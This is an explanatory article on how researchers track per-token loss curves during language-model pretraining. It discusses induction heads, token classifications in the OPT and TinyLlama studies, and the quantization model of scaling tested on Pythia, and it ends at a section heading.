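# Per-token and per-example loss curves during language-model pretraining

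## What a per-token loss curve is and why the average cannot stand in for it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. Pretraining, the first stage in making such a model, repeats one exercise over billions of tokens. As Vassar College (2025) outlines it for students, the model predicts the next word at each position in a body of text, and gradient descent improves the predictions through many small changes to the network's weights, each in a direction that lowers the error. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers.

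A model's average loss falls smoothly during pretraining, but its loss on a particular token in a particular text often does not. That loss may stay level for half of the training and then drop, or fall and later rise again. Several research groups have tracked the loss on individual tokens, but how much a model learns suddenly and how much it learns gradually is still an open question.

### From a probability to a loss

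Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, ask what word is likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". "Blue", "green" and "clear" are good candidates, but "refrigerator" is a poor one. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.20, and the text continues with "blue". The per-token loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.20, or 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model had given "blue" a probability of only 0.0001, the loss would have been 9.21 nats. At a probability of 0.90 it would be 0.11 nats, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. How the model divides the remaining probability among the other words does not affect the loss.

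An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, each gets a probability of about 1/50,000, so every curve starts at a loss of roughly 10.8 nats. A large drop from there does not necessarily mean that the model has learned to predict the token correctly. A fall of 5 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 148. That can take it from 0.005 to 0.74, which most people would call learning the token, but it can also take it from 0.0001 to 0.015, after which the model would still almost never produce it.

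Surprisal is the per-token loss measured in bits, using a base-two logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 1.61 nats above are 2.32 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss in nats, so a mean loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* explains perplexity as a branching factor, the number of words the model is in effect still choosing among.

### How researchers draw the curve

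Each per-token loss curve follows a token in context, meaning one token at one place in a text together with everything before it. "Blue" at the end of the Walden sentence and "blue" in a weather report therefore have separate curves.

Researchers set aside held-out text, which the model does not train on, so that a fall in loss cannot come from memorizing that text. They choose a fixed set of tokens from it. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Afterwards they run every checkpoint over the text and record its loss on each chosen token, which is the negative log of the probability it gives that token. This produces a table with one row per token and one column per checkpoint. A per-token loss curve is one row plotted against training step. The mean of a column is the aggregate loss at that checkpoint, which is what training plots usually show.

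Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured the loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different sequence, and for their small models saved 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, took ten tokens from each of 100,000 sequences and scored the resulting million tokens at 222 checkpoints. They did this for five runs, each a complete training from one random starting point with one ordering of the data.

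The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely a loss curve can show when a change happened. For their larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, most of them at doubling step numbers, with none between steps 65,536 and 131,072. If a token's loss fell in that gap, the plot would show the same two points whether the fall took ten steps or sixty thousand. Single-token losses are also noisy from one checkpoint to the next, so most studies fit a smoother curve to each token's losses before describing its shape.

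### What the average leaves out

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write the aggregate loss as a plain mean over the set of tokens *I*:

L(t) = (1/|I|) × Σ ℓᵢ(t)

where ℓᵢ(t) is the loss of token *i* at training step *t*. A mean of this sort fixes the sum of the curves and very little else about them.

Two imaginary models each reduce the loss on 1,000 tokens from 8 nats to 3 over 100,000 steps. In the first, a different token drops the full 5 nats in a single step every 100 steps, while the losses on the other tokens stay constant. Each drop lowers the mean by 5/1,000, or 0.005 nats, which is less than the thickness of the line on most plots, so the mean's path looks like a straight line. In the second, the loss on every token falls by 0.00005 nats at every step, and the mean also goes from 8 to 3. At step 50,000 both means are 5.5,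 but in the first model half the tokens are still at 8 and the other half are at 3.

The straight line is not essential to the example. Choose any falling curve M(t) from 8 to 3, including the usual one that drops quickly at first and then flattens. The gradual model reproduces it if every token follows M(t). The abrupt model reproduces it if the share of tokens that have already dropped by step *t* is

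F(t) = (8 − M(t)) / 5

because the mean is then 8 − 5F(t), which is M(t) again. With 1,000 tokens the match is good to 0.005 nats. A curve that flattens late in training only requires that many tokens drop early and few drop late.

The mean loss can fall while the loss on some tokens rises. If loss falls by 3 nats on 700 tokens and rises by 1 nat on the other 300, the mean falls by 1.8 nats.

A sharp drop in the aggregate does imply sharp drops among the tokens. The slope of the mean is the mean of the slopes, so at any moment at least one token must be falling as fast as the mean or faster. A smooth aggregate, however, is compatible with both smooth and sharp token curves. Sharp drops in the aggregate should be rare, because they require many tokens to drop at once. In the example above, 20 of the 1,000 tokens would have to fall in the same step to lower the mean by 0.1 nats.

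One has to follow each token's loss through training, because the spread of losses at one checkpoint does not show how each loss has changed. That spread distinguishes the two imaginary models at step 50,000, but real tokens do not all start and finish at the same levels. A group of real tokens at 8 nats and another at 3 could be hard and easy tokens whose losses have not changed for a long time.

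Psychologists met the same difficulty when studying people and animals. *Slow or sudden* traces the complaint to the 1930s, and *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recalls Estes's warning that a mean learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. In the latter's example, people must discover a rule for sorting objects. Each may find it suddenly, but at different times, so the group average mixes people who have the rule with people who don't, and learning appears slow.

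In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) guessed that a language model's smooth loss curve is the sum of many tiny sudden changes at different points in training. They had seen such changes in small networks trained on toy tasks, and they marked the extension to large models as speculation. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* likewise argues that sudden gains are frequent and that a single loss figure obscures them. Wang and colleagues have since rebuilt the aggregate curve of real models from fitted token-level steps. The arithmetic above allows this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a population of gradual curves would give the same aggregate.

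### The shapes a curve can take

A flat curve at a high loss belongs to a token the model never learns to predict, such as an arbitrary digit in a telephone number. A flat curve at a low loss usually means the model had learned the token before the first checkpoint under study.

Other curves fall, gradually or abruptly, and two numbers help describe the fall. The learning time is the point in training at which the fitted curve has completed half of its main fall. The transition width is the stretch of training over which the loss goes from 10% to 90% of the way through that fall. A curve is abrupt if most of its fall happens within a small part of training, but whether it counts as abrupt can depend on the threshold and on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic.

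A curve may also rise. An untrained model's loss starts near 10.8 nats, so a token whose loss only rose from the first step would end up worse than random guessing. Steady rises therefore appear mostly in studies that start measuring partway through training.

More often, a rise is part of a non-monotonic curve. A loss that falls and later rises for a sustained period is a case of forgetting, because the model used to predict the token better. At the start of training, a loss can also rise and then fall. Chang and colleagues found that their models first learned to match the overall frequencies of tokens. Since probabilities must sum to one, giving more probability to common tokens such as "the" and the comma leaves less for rarer tokens, whose loss rises until the model learns to use the context.

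### A sudden change that the average does show

Olsson and colleagues studied the best-known abrupt change in language-model pretraining, which involves induction heads. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the present one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. The standard form uses two heads in different layers. At each position, the earlier head records the token before that position. The later head uses those records to find the token that followed the previous A, and copies it. This works for any A and B, including random pairs that never occurred in training.

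To measure the effect, the researchers compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of a long context should do better on the later token. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it grew to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. In terms of probability, the later token's advantage rose from at most 16% to about 49%. Induction heads formed in the same window. In the small models, this window came somewhat earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens. The mean training loss fell regularly except for one visible bump in this window. Single-layer models, which cannot build the two-part mechanism, had neither the bump nor the increase in the gap.

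The researchers treated the 10,000 per-token losses at each checkpoint as one long vector and applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted each model's path along the first two directions, and the path of every model with more than one layer turned sharply during the window. So the change was broad, though the method does not show how many of the 10,000 curves were abrupt.

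They also plotted single tokens from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the window, the loss fell steeply on "leys", at the end of a repeated "The Dursleys". It rose on the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases of "Mrs" and the model now predicted that the pattern would continue. The same new mechanism lowered the loss on one token and raised it on another, but the mean showed only the net improvement. The researchers offered the passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence.

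The evidence that induction heads cause the change is strong for small models. When the researchers removed these heads from small attention-only models, almost all the benefit of a long context disappeared. They also altered the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models then went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier. Learning-rate warmup is a possible confound in the small models, because it lasted until 1.5 billion tokens, inside the transition window. But the altered models followed the same schedule and their transition still moved, which makes warmup a less likely explanation.

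For large models, the evidence is mostly a coincidence in timing across those 14 or 15 checkpoints, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may have formed at the same time. Later work also makes the event look less like a single jump. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* divides the training of a small language model into five stages and finds that the first part of the induction mechanism begins to form in one stage and the whole mechanism is completed in a later one.

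### Why the share of abrupt curves matters

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes, and some do so by studying sudden transitions during training. Because a sudden change happens at an identifiable point, they can compare the network just before and just after it and look for what is new, as Olsson and colleagues did. How much can be learned about training in general from these transitions depends on how common they are. A catalogue of them would cover much of what a model learns if the loss on most tokens falls abruptly, but if most tokens improve slowly, the transitions are an unusual sample that happens to be convenient to study.

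Olsson and colleagues add that sudden changes matter because undesired behavior might also appear without warning. That concern would hold even if abrupt learning turned out to be rare.

A count of abrupt token curves is also only indirect evidence about the network. One new mechanism can change the loss on thousands of tokens at once, as the induction heads did, and the loss on a single token may fall slowly because it depends on several mechanisms that form at different times. Even so, the count tests the assumption on the data the model is trained to predict, which a few well-chosen transitions cannot do.

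## OPT and TinyLlama tokens sorted by whether their loss rises or falls

The simplest way to sort thousands of token curves is to fit a straight line to each one and check whether it slopes up or down. Two research groups did this, one in 2022 and one in 2024. Both found many tokens whose loss had stopped changing, and some whose loss was rising while the average fell. Their counts are much less useful for judging how much of a model's learning is abrupt, because the fitted line slopes down whether the loss drops suddenly or declines slowly.

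In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022; peer-reviewed version July 2023), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues used saved checkpoints from OPT, Meta's family of openly released models, at six sizes: 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. Earlier studies of this kind had stopped at about 300 million. All six models share a tokenizer and a training set of 300 billion tokens, 180 billion of them distinct, so differences between their curves are unlikely to come from the data.

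### A straight line through each token's perplexity

Xia and colleagues used the first 2,048 tokens of 50 texts from PG-19, a collection of Project Gutenberg books. The first token of each text has no preceding context, so they excluded it, leaving 102,350 tokens. They report similar patterns on Wikipedia and film subtitles but omit those results.

They followed each token's perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by the probability the model gives it. To measure a trend, they chose a starting checkpoint *j*, for example the first one after 10% of training, divided every later perplexity by the perplexity at *j*, and fitted a line:

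PPLᵢ / PPLⱼ = α + β × (i − j)

Here *i* numbers the checkpoints, and β is the fitted change per checkpoint as a fraction of the starting perplexity. The class depends on β and its p-value, the probability that a curve with no trend would give a slope at least that steep.

- A token has an upward trend ("forgetting") if β is positive and the p-value is below 0.05.
- It has a downward trend ("still learning") if β is negative and the p-value is below 0.05.
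- It is stagnated ("already learned") if it has neither trend and both its first and its last perplexity lie within 5% of the geometric mean of the series.

Only about 60% of tokens meet one of these conditions, and the rest get no class. Xia and colleagues made the criteria strict so that the tokens in each class would really show its trend, but this leaves about 40% of tokens out of every result by class. On average, the loss on these unclassed tokens rose slightly and then fell in the three smallest models, and fell or stayed level in the three largest.

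A token can be labeled "already learned" without having low perplexity, because the rule doesn't depend on how high the perplexity is. A token that stays at 5,000 qualifies as well as one that stays at 1.01. In practice, the 5% band favors easy tokens. If the model's probability for a token varies between 0.97 and 0.99, its perplexity only moves between 1.03 and 1.01, well inside the band. A hard token whose loss varies by 0.1 nats from one checkpoint to the next will often fall outside it, since 5% in perplexity is only about 0.05 nats. This may be why Xia and colleagues found mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation and the later pieces of split words when they read through the stagnated tokens.

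They could not identify what the tokens with rising loss had in common. Neither part of speech nor position in the text distinguished these tokens from the rest.

Xia and colleagues plot the share of tokens in each class by model size and starting point, but don't give the percentages. The later the starting point, the more tokens are stagnated and the fewer are rising or falling. The researchers take this to mean that more tokens get learned as training goes on. That is plausible, but the classification rule would produce some of the same change by itself, because a later start leaves fewer checkpoints and a trend must then be more regular to reach significance. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a start at 10% of training leaves 16 checkpoints, and a correlation of about 0.50 between perplexity and checkpoint number is enough. A start at 40% leaves 11 checkpoints and requires a correlation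 of 0.60. A start at 80% would leave three and require 0.997, which is nearly a perfect line.

Comparisons between model sizes have the same weakness. The 125-million-parameter model has 25 checkpoints from the 10% mark onward, so a correlation of 0.40 is enough to classify a token as rising or falling. If tokens were equally noisy in both models, it would show more rising and falling tokens than the 13-billion-parameter model simply because it has more checkpoints.

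### The same tokens in larger and smaller models

The comparison across model sizes is the more informative part of the study. Xia and colleagues selected tokens by their loss curves in one model, then followed the same tokens in models of other sizes.

Tokens that stagnated after 10% of training in the 1.3-billion-parameter model were also flat in the larger models, but tokens that were flat in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in the smaller ones. The large model's flat tokens therefore roughly include the small model's.

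The rising tokens behaved less predictably. Xia and colleagues selected tokens whose perplexity rose after 10% of training in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In larger models, perplexity on these tokens first rose and then fell. They call this double descent, an existing term for test error that falls, rises and falls again as a model grows or trains for longer. For rising tokens selected from the 6.7-billion model, perplexity also rose in the larger models, but it fell again only in the 175-billion model. For those selected from the 175-billion model, perplexity mostly fell in the smaller models, though it rose in the 13- and 30-billion models at the very end of training.

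These results are consistent with a model getting worse at predicting certain tokens when it reaches a certain level of ability, then recovering if it improves enough. In this account, a small model finishes training before it recovers. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models first overfit to these tokens, learning patterns that do not carry over to new text, and later generalize better. They do not work out a mechanism, and they acknowledge that the effect could be an artifact of the data, the training objective or the optimization.

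A token enters the set only if its perplexity in the 1.3-billion-parameter model trended upward through the last checkpoint, so a token that rose in that model and then fell would usually be excluded. This selection partly explains why the small model keeps getting worse on these tokens while the large models recover.

Even if no token's loss had a trend, a significance threshold of 0.05 would class about 2.5% of tokens as rising by chance, or about 2,500 of the 102,350. The number of false rises would probably be higher, because losses at neighboring checkpoints are correlated, which makes false trends more common.

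Chance in one model cannot easily explain why loss on the same tokens also rises in the larger models, though, because those are separate training runs that Xia and colleagues did not use to choose the tokens. The rise and later fall in the larger models' loss therefore look real, but it remains doubtful that the 1.3-billion-parameter model behaves differently from them.

It is also doubtful that any single token goes through the whole double descent. The curves are averages over the selected tokens, and an average can rise and then fall even if no token does both. For example, if the loss on 50 of 100 tokens rises by 1 nat early on and stays there, and the loss on the other 50 stays level until it later falls by 2 nats, the mean rises by 0.5 nats and then falls by 1. Distinguishing this from true double descent would require looking at the tokens separately.

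### Models compared at equal validation perplexity

Most of these plots show perplexity against training compute. Xia and colleagues replotted them against validation perplexity, the model's perplexity on a broad held-out set of books, news, subtitles and other text. The curves for the different model sizes then largely coincided. When a large model early in training and a small model late in training have the same validation perplexity, they also have about the same perplexity on the flat tokens, the falling tokens and most groups of rising tokens.

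The one exception was the set of rising tokens picked from the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On those tokens, that model's loss rose steadily, while the larger models' losses rose and fell together. One would expect this from the selection problem, since the only model that differs is the one whose curves were used to pick the tokens. In further plots of rising tokens picked from the 6.7-, 13- and 30-billion-parameter models, the model used for selection again differed from the others.

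Xia and colleagues conclude that language models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order. The evidence supports this for groups of tokens within one family of models. It does not show that the models' losses match on individual tokens, because two models can have the same mean loss on a group while each does better on a different half of it. Xia and colleagues also caution that the relationship could be weaker between models with different training data or architectures.

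The researchers looked for text on which small models do better than large ones. Replacing 20% to 100% of the words in a passage with random ones did not work, because larger models had lower perplexity even on pure noise. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions did not work either. So they used the models to generate the text. At each step they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's, discarded the negative values, rescaled the rest and chose the next token from what remained. The results were grammatical but odd. For example, one passage continued the words "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with a statement that the day was not that great.

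Final perplexity on these texts increased with model size, including for OPT models not used to generate them and for GPT-Neo, a different family with different training data. The 125-million-parameter model kept improving on the texts throughout training. The 1.3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse, and larger models also came to give such text less probability. A rise in loss can therefore accompany progress. A model that writes fluently but not yet sensibly gives too much probability to fluent nonsense, and its loss on the nonsense rises as it corrects this. Xia and colleagues do not show that the rising tokens in ordinary books have the same cause. The generated texts are also a second exception to the rule of equal perplexity, since models with the same validation perplexity differed on them.

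### Tasks that seem to arrive suddenly

The comparison of sizes is also relevant to the better-known abrupt gains on some tests, where small models do no better than guessing and large ones do well. Xia and colleagues examined 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and gave the model two solved examples before each question. They picked out six "breakthrough" tasks, on which final accuracy stays low until the models reach a critical size, and 12 on which it improves steadily with size. One breakthrough task involves Swahili and English proverbs, and another descriptions of lines of code.

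Accuracy on the breakthrough tasks was noisy but grew gradually during training. Average accuracy across the six tasks climbed steeply once validation perplexity fell below 8. Around the same point, the perplexities of the right and wrong answers, which had been falling together, began to separate in the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models.

A jump across sizes is compatible with a gradual climb through training. There are only six sizes, and the largest is almost six times the next largest, so any change between those two looks like a jump. Checkpoints along one run are much closer together. Xia and colleagues link the result to work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who found in 2023 that many sudden gains with size become gradual under a different measure of performance.

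We can't infer from this that single tokens behave the same way, because a task's accuracy is an average over up to 1,000 questions and can hide sudden changes, just as the mean loss can.

### Further training on mathematical text

The second group, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), used a rule that assigns every token to a class and reported the share of tokens in each. In *RHO-1*, they wanted to find out which tokens are worth training on. They took TinyLlama, an already trained 1.1-billion-parameter model, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens and measured its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens.

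They fitted a straight line to each token's loss and subtracted the line's value at the first checkpoint from its value at the last. A token counted as rising if this fitted change was above 0.2 and falling if it was below −0.2. They split the remaining tokens by whether their actual loss at the last checkpoint was above or below the mean loss over all tokens at that checkpoint.

| Class | Fitted change in loss | Loss at the last checkpoint | Share of tokens |
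|---|---|---|---|
| Stays low | between −0.2 and 0.2 | at or below the mean | 51% |
| Falls | below −0.2 | any | 26% |
| Rises | above 0.2 | any | 12% |
| Stays high | between −0.2 and 0.2 | above the mean | 11% |

A change of 0.2 nats in loss multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 1.22. A token in the "falls" class may therefore have improved only modestly, for example from a probability of 0.50 to 0.61. Lin and colleagues call the falling class "high to low" and the rising class "low to high", but neither class requires a particular starting loss, so a token whose loss rises from 6 to 6.3 nats counts as "low to high".

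Lin and colleagues dispute Xia and colleagues' label "already learned" for tokens with flat loss curves. They argue that the model already predicts some of these tokens well, but that others stay hard, perhaps because the text is unpredictable at that point. The objection is fair, and the 11% of tokens whose loss stays high support it. However, Lin and colleagues separate low losses from high ones at the mean, which is a rough cutoff. Losses are usually skewed, with a few very high values pulling up the mean, so most tokens fall below it. If the mean were 2 nats, a token at 1.5 nats would count as staying low, although the model gives it a probability of only 0.22. The 51% of tokens classed as staying low may therefore include many that the model doesn't predict well.

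Some tokens in the two "stay" classes also have unsteady losses. Every token must be assigned to a class, so one whose loss swings widely but has no overall trend is placed in "stays low" or "stays high" according to its loss at the final checkpoint. Lin and colleagues plot several such tokens and report that many with large swings come from messy text, such as made-up symbols, gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references. Conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks in normal text fluctuated too.

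Noise matters even more for the 12% that rise. Suppose a token's loss has no trend but varies independently from one checkpoint to the next with a standard deviation of 0.25 nats. Over 16 checkpoints, the fitted change will exceed 0.2 about 16% of the time and fall below −0.2 equally often. Noise of this size would alone produce more rising tokens than Lin and colleagues found. With a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, fewer than 1% of trendless tokens would count as rising, so nearly all of the 12% would be genuine. Real tokens differ widely in how noisy they are, and Lin and colleagues do not estimate the noise. Repeated runs can help distinguish genuine rises from noise, and Chang and colleagues measured forgetting in five runs.

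TinyLlama had already finished its general pretraining, so the 26% is only the share of tokens whose loss still fell when a trained model moved on to mathematics. The share must be far larger over a whole pretraining run, in which almost every curve starts at around 10 nats. Some of the rising tokens may also reflect the change of subject, as the model loses general patterns that helped predict them. Lin and colleagues plotted the same four classes for Mistral-7B, a larger model, but it had also finished its pretraining beforehand.

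They used these observations to argue for training on only selected tokens. Their method compares the model's loss on each token with that of a reference model trained on high-quality text, and keeps the tokens where the gap is largest. Training on 60% of the tokens gave an average accuracy of 38.1% on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same data. This is good evidence that tokens differ in how useful they are to train on, but it doesn't test the four classes, because the selection doesn't use them.

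In that experiment, the perplexity of the tokens that Lin and colleagues' method selected first rose and then fell, much as in the larger OPT models. They suggest that the way they selected the tokens may have caused this.

### Where sudden drops go

Xia and colleagues knew of the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues had linked to induction heads, but they report finding no such change and say that everything they examined developed steadily. They had little chance of finding one with the checkpoints they used. The table converts the first two checkpoints of each OPT model from training steps to training tokens.

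| OPT model | Tokens per step | Checkpoints | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.5 million | 36 | 1 billion tokens | 3 billion tokens |
| 1.3B | 1 million | 22 | 2 billion | 6 billion |
| 6.7B | 2 million | 21 | 4 billion | 12 billion |
| 13B and 30B | 4 million | 18 each | 8 billion | 24 billion |
| 175B | 2 million | 32 | 8 billion | 16 billion |

If the OPT models also went through the change between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the three largest finished it before their first checkpoint, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model started and finished it between two checkpoints. In any case, a trend that starts at 10% of training leaves out the first 30 billion tokens.

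*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that the 160-million-parameter model in Pythia, another family with public checkpoints, had a mean loss of 3.73 nats after 1,000 steps and 2.68 after 10,000. The loss started near 10.8 nats, so almost 90% of the fall over the first 10,000 steps came in the first 1,000. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the model's accuracy on a task of choosing between two names dropped below chance and then recovered, while the mean loss kept falling. The first two checkpoints of most OPT models are 4,000 steps apart, so they could easily have missed a similar dip.

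The regression uses checkpoint number instead of training step, which makes it hard to judge the speed of later changes in the 1.3-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints get further apart as training proceeds. Of the 14 intervals between the 10% mark and the last checkpoint, the first three cover 10,000 steps and the other 11 cover 220,000. A drop lasting those first 10,000 steps takes up 4% of the training after the 10% mark but 21% of the axis, so it looks far more gradual than it was. Xia and colleagues state that the spacing should not affect their analysis. That is reasonable for the direction of a trend, and the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models have evenly spaced checkpoints.

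The main difficulty is the straight line, which better checkpoints would not solve. Suppose a token's loss falls by 0.5 nats over 16 evenly spaced checkpoints, with no noise. The table shows how each rule would classify the token, depending on when the fall happens.

| How the 0.5 nats are lost | Rule for OPT | Rule for TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily throughout | downward | falls (fitted change −0.50) |
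| All at once, halfway | downward (correlation −0.87) | falls (fitted change −0.71) |
| All at once, between the first two checkpoints | no class (correlation −0.42) | stays low or stays high (fitted change −0.17) |

Both rules put the steady decline and the sudden drop halfway in the same class. When the sudden drop comes right at the start, the OPT rule leaves the token unclassified, because the correlation is too weak for a downward trend and the first perplexity is 60% above the geometric mean, far outside the band for stagnated tokens. The TinyLlama rule classifies the token as unchanged. A drop between the last two checkpoints would have the same result.

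Tokens with abrupt loss curves could therefore be among the falling tokens, the flat ones, or the 40% of OPT tokens without a class, so the published shares don't usefully limit how many there are. Counting them requires a fit that measures how long a fall takes as well as whether the loss rises or falls, such as the step-shaped curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to single tokens in 2026.

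## Pythia tokens that improve sharply or gradually with model size

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that everything a language model learns comes in discrete pieces, each learned suddenly, and that the mean loss falls smoothly because there are so many pieces. However, the paper found that most individual tokens in real models improved gradually with model size. The theory can explain this, but in a way that makes it hard to test on tokens.

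### From discrete units to a power law

The mean loss falls roughly as a power law in model size, so each doubling of the number of parameters lowers it by about the same percentage. Yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. To explain both patterns, Michaud and colleagues suppose that knowledge consists of "quanta", indivisible modules that each do something such as retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. Their hypothesis has three parts.

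- A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends on which quanta it has.
- Some quanta reduce the mean loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. A larger model gets further down the same list.
- The share of tokens that need each quantum follows a power law down the list.

For the simplest derivation, they also assume that each token needs only one quantum. The loss on a token is *b* before the model learns its quantum and *a* afterwards, with the same two values for every token. The share of tokens that need the *k*-th quantum is

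p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1), a value of the Riemann zeta function, is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all *k*. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. In a model with the first *n* quanta, only the tokens that need a later quantum still have the higher loss, so the mean is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

An integral approximates the sum in brackets. The integral of k^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity is n^−α / α, which gives

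L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The loss above the floor *a* therefore falls as n^−α. Three further assumptions relate the number of quanta to the quantities that researchers control.

- **Model size.** If every quantum takes up *C* parameters, a model with *N* parameters has room for N/C of them. The excess loss then falls as N^−α.
- **Amount of data, when the model sees the same examples repeatedly.** Suppose the model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A dataset of *D* examples contains about D × p(k) examples of the *k*-th quantum, so the last one the model learns is the one for which D × p(n) = τ. That makes *n* proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).
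- **Training steps, when every example is new.** If the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p(k), the *k*-th takes T × k^(α+1) steps, where *T* is the time for the first. After *S* steps the model has (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, and the exponent is again α/(α+1).

For example, suppose α = 1, the loss on a token is 6 nats before the model learns the token's quantum and 1 nat afterwards, and the model needs 100 examples of each quantum to learn it.

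| Quanta learned | Tokens still at 6 nats | Mean loss | Examples in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.289 nats | 16,000 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 1.148 nats | 66,000 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 1.075 nats | 263,000 |

Doubling either the number of quanta or the model size roughly halves the amount by which the mean loss exceeds 1 nat. The same reduction takes four times as much data, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/2. Learning the 11th quantum lowers the loss on 0.5% of the tokens by 5 nats, but lowers the mean by only 0.025 nats. Learning the 41st lowers the mean by less than 0.002 nats.

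The power law in the loss comes almost entirely from the assumed power law in the frequencies. The mean loss would follow nearly the same curve if the loss on each group of tokens fell gradually over a doubling of model size.

### A task built from 500 small puzzles

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data they call multitask sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 100 random task bits and 500 control bits, with exactly one control bit on. That bit indicated which of 500 subtasks to solve, and each subtask was to compute the parity of its own three task bits. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common one came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

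They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps. The mean loss fell approximately as a power law in network size, in data and in training steps. During training, the loss on a single subtask stayed level and then dropped, usually earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones. Each subtask also had a rough threshold in network size and in amount of data, below which networks failed it and above which they solved it.

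The exponents fit less well. A subtask ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as many steps to learn, instead of the predicted ten, so the mean loss fell faster than expected over training, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The exponents for data were also too high when α was small. Michaud and colleagues think this may be because they stopped each run when the mean test loss was lowest, before the network had learned every subtask it could. When they counted the subtasks that networks learned after that point, the relation to the amount of data was roughly as predicted.

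The experiment shows that sharp drops can produce a smooth mean in a real network, but the choice of task favors sharp drops. Knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help a network guess the parity, so partial knowledge doesn't lower its loss. In language, partial knowledge usually helps. For example, a model that can predict that a noun comes next can give more probability to the right noun, even if it can't yet predict which noun it is. Michaud and colleagues present the task as a proof of concept for data with the right structure and leave open whether natural text has that structure.

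### Ten million tokens in seven models

For natural text, Michaud and colleagues used seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. The models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters that convert tokens to and from vectors. All seven trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. The researchers recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set.

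The mean loss of the first six models followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the size lowers the loss by about 6%. The estimate excludes the largest model, which did not fit the trend.

Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. These losses contributed little to the mean loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats). The models gave those tokens probabilities between about 1/32 and 1/1,000.

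The distribution of Pythia losses does not have the two peaks that the simplest version of the theory predicts, in which every token's loss is either *a* or *b*. This is evidence against fixed values of *a* and *b*, but not against discrete learning in general, because tokens whose losses start and finish at many different levels would blur the two peaks together.

Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on single tokens against model size. They borrow two terms from genetics, where a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene and a polygenic trait depends on many. The loss on a monogenic token depends on a single quantum, so it should drop sharply at one model size. The loss on a polygenic token depends on several quanta and should improve at several sizes.

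The study reports, based on inspecting many curves, that most tokens improve at several model sizes and are therefore probably polygenic, while the loss on some drops at one size. The printed curves are extreme examples of each kind. The study doesn't count either kind or state a rule for calling a drop sharp, so it gives only the impression that abrupt tokens are a minority.

Even the sharp examples are uncertain. Neighboring model sizes differ by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so a drop between two of them could be instantaneous, spread over more than a doubling in size, or anything in between. Each size also had only one training run, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some sharp drops could be noise. A fluke that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear about 100 times in 10 million tokens, the number available here.

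### A drop across sizes and a drop during training

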